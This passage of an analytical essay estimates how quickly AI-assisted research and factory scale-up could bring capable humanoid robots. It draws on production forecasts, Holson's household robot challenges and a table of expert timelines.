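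Faster research looks more valuable when measured by the number of robots on a given date. While the fleet is growing, a head start of 3.2 years means about 9 times as many robots if the fleet doubles every year, and about 84 times as many if it doubles every six months. Fast production therefore makes early research more valuable, even though the number of years saved is the same.

All three doubling times are plausible. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (April 2026), Denain and Rivière ask what would happen if robots suddenly became very useful at the end of 2027, when they expect makers to be producing about 200,000 humanoids a year. They think output of 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030 is clearly achievable, which means doubling every 9 to 12 months. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible, a doubling every 6 to 8 months. Bank of America forecasts 90,000 shipments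 in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030, a doubling about every 13 months, according to Finance.ua's *Маск спрогнозував появу мільярда гуманоїдних роботів за 10 років*. JPMorgan forecasts slower growth in US production, from 300,000–400,000 in 2030 to about 1.5 million in 2035, a doubling in a little over two years, according to Laurente-Ticong's *JPMorgan Forecasts 1.5 Million US Humanoid Robots by 2035*.

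Denain and Rivière assume that people run the factories and that robots don't yet help to build robots. Robots could later do much of this work. But even Davidson and Hadshar, who expect an industrial explosion, estimate that fully autonomous robot factories would copy themselves only about once a year with current physical technology.

The example also assumes that the fleet doesn't grow during development, but companies are already building factories. If the fleet doubled every two years during development and every year afterwards, the total would be 14 years without AI's help and 12.4 years with it. Faster research would then save 1.6 years instead of 3.2. Many of the early robots would wear out before the software was ready, but their factories and suppliers would remain.

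If research finished unexpectedly early, robot production might lag behind. Denain and Rivière estimate that building a new factory takes 6 to 9 months in China if money is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. They also estimate that the world makes only enough precision reducers (gear units that turn a motor's speed into force) for about 500,000 humanoids a year. They expect that limit to rise as suppliers respond to demand, but suppliers would need some warning.

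### Whether frontier models could bypass the slow steps

The share of development that AI can speed up might not stay near half. In *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (Foundation for American Innovation, August 2026), Amelia Michael argues that frontier models could bypass the way robots improve today instead of just speeding it up.

At the time, better frontier models rarely led to better robots. Many robot policies contain a small vision-language model that recognizes objects and interprets instructions. Physical Intelligence's π0 used one with 3 billion parameters, and Figure's Helix used one with 7 billion. Michael points out that once such a model can reliably tell a cup from a bowl, a more capable one doesn't necessarily make the arm move better. So robotics companies mostly scaled up their own models on their own data.

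Michael thinks this could change quite suddenly once frontier models pass some threshold of ability. The models might control robots directly, or they might change how developers train robot policies, in any of three ways. A model could work out the friction and other physics of a scene and build a simulation realistic enough that a policy trained in it works on a real robot straight away. It could infer the movements and forces missing from existing video, so that developers could train on it. Or it could invent architectures and training methods that need far less data.

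None of these would necessarily require much new data from robots. For example, a laboratory could use a newly released model to build a very realistic simulation and soon train a capable policy in it. Trends in robot data would then be misleading, because they would describe progress on an approach that developers had abandoned. A change like this would raise $s$ in the formula. If $s$ rose from 50% to 90%, the eight years of development in the example would shrink to 2.2 years instead of 4.8.

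Michael does not predict that this will happen. She sees a very real possibility that capable robots need data that people can collect only by slow means such as teleoperation. As possible evidence, she notes that coding agents had not yet dramatically sped up robotics, despite being very useful in many neighboring fields. The usual approach of training larger VLAs on more data could also get robots to human level first, in which case help from frontier models would hardly matter.

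Events since August support part of her argument. The direct-control route advanced a lot with GPT-6 Astra, which came out two and a half weeks later. The evidence for the three training routes is more mixed:

- **Simulation.** The agents in SimEX still needed a few real trials to correct their simulations. A model can't work out from general physics how slippery one particular worn sponge is.
- **Existing video.** Force is partly visible, which helps. Holson told Scientific American that a camera close to a robot's fingers shows how the rubber and the object deform, and that a policy can infer forces from this. But most existing video comes from much farther away.
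- **Training methods.** Better training on the same recordings has already raised success by more than large amounts of extra video would have. This seems the most likely of the three to bring a sudden improvement.

A different objection is that software is only part of the problem. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* argues that today's hardware would limit robots even with perfect simulations and the best possible learning algorithm. A human hand has around 17,000 touch receptors, while one Unitree hand has 94 touch sensors. AI could propose new materials for artificial skin or muscles, but someone would still have to make them and test how they hold up after a month of hard use.

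A reader of that article replied that people can learn to operate almost any remote-controlled robot within hours, so very capable AI should be able to as well. This suggests that if a person can do a job by remote control with a given robot, better software could in principle do it too; otherwise, the robot needs better hardware. People can already do many household chores this way, though slowly, so software probably has a lot of room to improve before hardware becomes the main limit. Repairs that depend on touch are more likely to need new robot hands.

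### Holson's household challenges

One of the few tests of forecasts about robot abilities began in September 2025, when Holson published 15 household tasks in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, with a bronze, a silver and a gold task in each of five categories. The robot had to act on its own, be filmed without cuts, and take no more than ten times as long as Holson had. He expected robots to do some of the bronze tasks within a month or two, and thought the hardest tasks might take a year to a year and a half.

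On December 22, Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reported success at ten of the 15 tasks, including getting through a self-closing door, using a key, making a peanut butter sandwich and washing a greasy pan. Scientific American counts eleven, probably because it includes peeling an orange, which the robot did with a tool, against the rules. Two other groups had got through a simpler door and rolled matched socks, which brought the total to 12.

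Holson wrote afterwards that this was about a year and three months faster than he had expected. He had thought some of the tasks would require many-fingered hands as well as a sense of touch, but he said in comments quoted in Robots and Startups' *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain in challenge* that simple pincer grippers had been enough. Much of the surprise was therefore that a problem he expected to take years of hardware development took several hours of demonstrations.

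The results are much weaker evidence that robots are ready for homes. A single good video was enough to win a medal. Physical Intelligence's policies completed 72% of the steps on average but finished the whole task only about half the time, and the robot took four to ten times as long as a person on almost all tasks. The company also trained the robot separately for each task. An ordinary vision-language model, trained on the same demonstrations but without the company's earlier robot data, never finished a task and completed only 9% of the steps. So the few hours of demonstrations per task were enough only because the company had already spent years collecting other data.

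Most of the tasks that nobody had done were difficult because of the robot's body. For instance, Holson had guessed that hanging up a dress shirt was 3 to 10 years away, and Physical Intelligence's gripper was too wide to fit inside the sleeve.

In January 2026, Holson set 15 harder tasks in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*. They include hammering in a nail, catching an egg, separating its yolk, and putting on a duvet cover within 46 minutes. By about the start of September, Understanding AI had found no announced solution to any of them. This suggests that the fast results of 2025 came from tasks that suited existing methods, but the evidence is fairly weak because it isn't clear how many companies have tried the harder tasks.

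Holson used to think home robots were at least 15 years away and now says at least six. He considers reliability and safety the biggest remaining obstacle, because a policy that works on one table may fail with different lighting or a different sock. Each step toward handling such changes seems to take about ten times as much data. At that rate, a task that takes nine hours of demonstrations would need 900 hours after two steps.

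### What forecasters treat as the slowest stage

Forecasts for general-purpose robots range from under two years to several decades, partly because they are about different things and partly because forecasters disagree about which stage will take longest.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of METR and Timothy B. Lee of Understanding AI debate when AI systems and robots could maintain themselves and multiply without any human labor, which is much harder than being useful. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World* includes an earlier forecast by Rodney Brooks.

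| Forecaster | Forecast | Slowest stage | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Gajewski, Pantograph (November 2026) | A robot that can assemble its own kind in under two years | Reliable dexterity | Hindustan Times |
| Ajeya Cotra | Self-sustaining AI and robots, more likely than not within 10 years | The AI controlling the robot | Cotra and Lee |
| Benjie Holson (2026) | Home robots in at least 6 years | Reliability and safety | Scientific American |
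| Experts cited by The Economist (November 2026) | First million humanoids in US homes in 5 to 15 years | Public resistance, mainly outside homes | Infobae |
| Rodney Brooks (September 2025) | Over 10 years to the first profitable humanoid, even with minimal dexterity | Touch and dexterity | Scientific American |
| Timothy B. Lee | 10 to 20 years from a working prototype to 100 million or more robots | Durability and repair | Cotra and Lee |
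| Understanding AI (September 2026) | Many years, maybe decades, before robots overcome the obstacles to matching workers | Handling objects, and transfer to new settings | Understanding AI |

Gajewski, co-founder of the Californian robotics lab Pantograph, argues that planning is already solved, so once a robot can reliably perform a series of dexterous acts, existing AI can string them together into complex tasks. Recent tests partly support this, since frontier models steered a simulated humanoid around a warehouse perfectly but couldn't load a washing machine. The publication Understanding AI questions whether planning and movement can be separated so neatly, because people often learn something during one step that changes the rest of the plan. Memory is also a limit, as Physical Intelligence's latest model can remember at most 15 minutes of what it has done.

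Two years seems too short to develop a robot that could replace factory workers in general, but it could be enough for one that assembles copies of itself in a workspace built for the purpose. Such a robot would be impressive but wouldn't change the economy much at first, because its motors, gears and chips would still come from other factories, where people would still do much of the work.

Lee's forecast starts from the prototype that Gajewski's ends with. If a prototype with most human abilities existed by late 2028, Lee's 10 to 20 years would put 100 million robots between 2038 and 2048. Going from 50,000 to 100 million takes about 11 doublings, so Lee is assuming that the fleet doubles every 11 to 22 months, which isn't especially slow. He agrees with Cotra that production growth is quite predictable once it has started. He is less sure how long it will take to make robots durable, which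 matters because nobody will buy one that has to go back to the factory every week. His example is Starship's delivery robots, simple boxes on wheels that seemed ready to spread everywhere six years earlier but still haven't.

Elon Musk expects at least a billion humanoids within ten years because he thinks the number will roughly double every year. But growing from the 60,000 or so humanoids that makers will ship in 2026 to a billion would take about 14 doublings, or 14 years at Musk's rate. To reach a billion in ten years, the fleet would have to double about every eight and a half months.

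Roboticists are more skeptical. At a recent conference in China, thousands of engineers heard a debate on whether humanoids would replace most human workers by 2050. Nautilus' *Are Humanoid Robots the End of Human Work?* reports that the vast majority voted no before the debate, and even more did after it. They know the difficulties well, but Holson's first challenges show that a roboticist can be far too pessimistic about the next year.

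Forecasts also differ on where robots will arrive first. The Economist expects them to start in homes, partly because many household chores need too little strength to be dangerous. Fortune (2026), reporting on Bank of America's research in March, calls the household humanoid "a 2040s story". It cites a projection that 72% of humanoids installed by 2027 will be in warehouses, car plants and other factories. Boston Dynamics' chief executive suggested early in 2026 that robots would enter homes in perhaps five to ten years, after they had learned factory work. Robots that have to work without human help seem more likely to start in factories, because employers there can control the surroundings and keep a technician on site.

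The economic effects depend partly on which work robots do first. GDP doesn't count unpaid housework, so a million robots folding their owners' laundry would save people a lot of time but add little to measured output, apart from the sale of the robots. The same robots would add more to measured output in warehouses or care homes.

How much time faster research can save also depends on which forecast is right. Making half of the work five times as fast would save eight years if robots would otherwise need another 20 years of development, but less than ten months if they would need only two. In the two-year case, nearly all the remaining wait would be for production. Gajewski's two-year forecast probably already includes help from AI, so the additional saving could be even smaller. People who expect capable robots very soon should therefore care more about factories, parts and durability than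 about speeding up research further.
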